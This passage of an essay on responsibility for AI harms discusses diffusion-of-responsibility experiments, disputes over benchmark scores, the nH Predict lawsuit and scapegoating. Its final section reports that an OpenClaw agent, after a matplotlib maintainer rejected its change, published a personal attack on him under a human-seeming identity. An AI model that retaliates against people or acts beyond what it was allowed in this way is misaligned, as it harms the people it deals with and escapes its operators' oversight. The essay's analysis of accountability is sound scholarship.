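The participants' answers fit this model. Those who thought their choice was unlikely to be decisive took the money more often. In a second experiment, uninvolved observers made similar estimates to the participants, which suggests that participants did not adopt this belief just to excuse themselves. A minority ignored the odds, and 17.9% of those who saw no chance of saving the mice refused the money anyway.

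In the second experiment, participants chose between keeping €10 and giving €15 to a charity for children with cancer. Of those who decided alone, 39.7% kept the money. In groups where one selfish choice destroyed the whole group's €120 donation, 58.3% kept it. When group members chose in turn and could see earlier choices, 72.1% kept it. After someone had destroyed the donation, about 95% of those who chose later kept the money.

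The participants who expected someone else to take the money were nearly always right. Even if group members had refused as often as people deciding alone, the chance that all eight would refuse would have been only 0.54⁸, or about 0.7%. So the no-difference claim was true of almost everyone in the mouse experiment, although any group could have saved its mice if all its members had refused.

The expectation also made more people behave selfishly. Here the extra selfish choices did no further damage, because one was enough to kill all the mice. But in many markets, harm grows with the number of companies taking part, so telling managers that refusing is pointless may lead them to do more harm.

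These results also count against the idea that incentives leave people no choice. About half the people who decided alone turned the money down. However, €10 is a small temptation. A company can also select its managers far more carefully than the researchers selected their students, although that selection is itself a decision by the board.

### Young's duty without blame

Iris Marion Young held that everyone who contributes to an unjust structure should join with others to change it, whether or not they are to blame for past injustice. Being replaceable does not excuse someone from this duty. A shopper whose boycott would go unnoticed can still join a campaign for better factory laws.

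Responsibility can be shared unequally. Branford and Kraft, who draw on Young in their criticism of AI benchmarks, say that rich and influential laboratories should bear more of the responsibility for reform because they can do more.

The objection is that a larger duty to help in future still excuses powerful people for what they have already done. In the benchmark case, for example, OpenAI paid for the creation of FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test made by the research organisation Epoch AI. According to Branford and Kraft, the two kept their partnership secret until December 2024, when OpenAI announced its o3 model and used the test to advertise it. They also had only a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train the model on the test. In another case, Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, said that the benchmark results for the company's Llama 4 models "were fudged a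 little bit".

The race for high scores helps explain both episodes, but a promise to improve benchmarks would not settle whether either company had misled people. Young's account works well for a doctoral student who reports the same scores as everyone else because journals expect them. A company that hides its link to a test should bear the duty to help reform the practice in addition to any blame.

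A shared duty is also weak in practice because everyone can wait for someone else to start. The mouse experiment suggests that this can happen easily.

### Shielding the powerful and hunting for scapegoats

Some critics warn that describing harms as structural protects executives and governments. *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm* (Killoran and Park, 2026) discusses a lawsuit against the US insurer UnitedHealth over an algorithm called nH Predict. Families of patients who died allege that the company used it to deny care the patients' doctors had approved. They also allege that UnitedHealth knew the tool was wrong 90% of the time and counted on fewer than 1% of patients appealing. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and says human reviewers made every coverage decision.

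No court has decided who is right. If the families are, describing the case as a failure of "the system" would hide managers' choice to keep using a tool they knew was faulty. The algorithm's complexity would not excuse them either. As Killoran and Park point out, investigators in aviation and pharmaceuticals can rarely trace every cause, but they can still hold people responsible for decisions about design and use.

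Others warn that the search for culprits produces scapegoats and leaves the causes in place. Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado (2025), in *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability*, criticise the habit of blaming individual users, as when people are asked to be less polite to chatbots to save energy. They cite research on the climate debate suggesting that personal and systemic accounts of responsibility compete for limited public attention, so that arguing about each other's habits leaves people less time for laws and company policy.

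That evidence concerns users, who have little power over how companies design AI. It doesn't show that blaming a chief executive for her own decision would have the same effect. But something similar could happen if the public loses interest once she resigns and the board gives her successor the same bonus scheme.

Hindsight can also mislead investigators. Suppose a safety manager receives a hundred serious warnings in a year, and one of them concerns a fault that later kills someone. Investigators who read only that warning will think the danger was obvious. To judge the manager fairly, they need to read the other ninety-nine and ask what a careful person could have done about all hundred. Robbie Miller's email to Uber is better evidence than a lucky prediction would be, because he described accidents and rule-breaking that he said were already happening.

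These two warnings often apply to the same mistake, even though they seem to conflict. Killoran and Park describe scapegoating as moving blame onto weaker targets, which shields more powerful ones. Blaming only Rafaela Vasquez for the crash in Tempe would leave out the managers who had removed the second operator, and so would blaming nobody.

An inquiry should look beyond whoever was nearest to the harm and judge each person by what they knew at the time. It should also recommend changes to the incentives, because even a justified punishment may leave the next manager with the same reasons to cut corners.

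### OpenClaw and the claim that accountability is impossible

In *No One to Blame*, Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) argue that some arrangements of people, software and institutions make accountability unachievable "regardless of effort", which is a stronger claim than that culprits are hard to find. They call this constitutive unaccountability. Accountability, in their sense, requires someone who can explain what happened, accept judgement and face consequences, and they say nobody can fill that role under these arrangements.

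They drew up 20 conditions from 15 academic papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals, and turned each into a question. For example, they ask whether it is clear which organisation is accountable when several are involved, and whether people can supervise the system at the speed it works. They then applied the questions to OpenClaw, open-source software for running AI agents that carry out long tasks with little supervision.

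In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a popular library for drawing graphs. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the library, rejected it. The agent then wrote and published a personal attack on him. It had accounts on several websites under a human-seeming identity, and for more than a week nobody could identify the person running it. Nguyen and colleagues found 17 of their 20 conditions in this case.

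That number is less decisive than it sounds. One question is whether the AI system has the characteristics of a natural person, and another is whether it can understand, experience or learn from consequences. Given the researchers' own view of AI, both answers would be no for any current system, including one whose manufacturer was plainly liable. They also warn that they examined one unusually autonomous system using three public sources, so the high score may partly reflect their choice of case.

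"Regardless of effort" also applies only while the arrangement stays as it is. Nguyen and colleagues say that people can remedy most of the conditions they identify by using existing measures or by changing laws and incentives. The exceptions arise because software cannot suffer punishment or feel remorse, which rules out only the software as a culprit. A computer science professor they interviewed compared AI to a dog that bites someone, where the victim sues the owner rather than the dog.

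Shambaugh's agent had an owner too. Nguyen and colleagues themselves write that the operator "could have prevented the behavior". But that person was hard to find, partly because nobody had to register the agent before deploying it.

Other parts of the arrangement were also choices. OpenClaw's developers released it under a licence that disclaims all liability. They let the agent rewrite the file that describes its personality, and their default template included the lines "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone." Open-source projects normally keep a public record of who changed what and when, so such decisions may be easier to trace than a private company's, even if some contributors use false names. Commercial pressure was one of the three conditions the researchers did not detect, although they caution that it may not be visible in their sources.

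Tracing those decisions doesn't prove that anyone deserves blame for the attack. A developer who wrote a playful template may not have foreseen that an agent would attack a stranger, and most open-source licences disclaim liability for ordinary reasons. But anyone who keeps the same settings after a well-publicised incident like this one knows more than the original developers did, which brings the case closer to what McKeown calls avoidable injustice.

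Perhaps no one decided on the combination as a whole. OpenClaw's developers, the companies that supply its language models, the people who write its add-ons and the owners of the websites where it posts each control one part. Possibly none of them intended an agent that could attack someone and leave nobody to answer for it. The operator comes closest to having made that decision, by putting the parts together and switching the agent on. Legislators can set rules for the whole arrangement, by requiring people to register such agents or by making operators pay for the damage whether or not they were careless.
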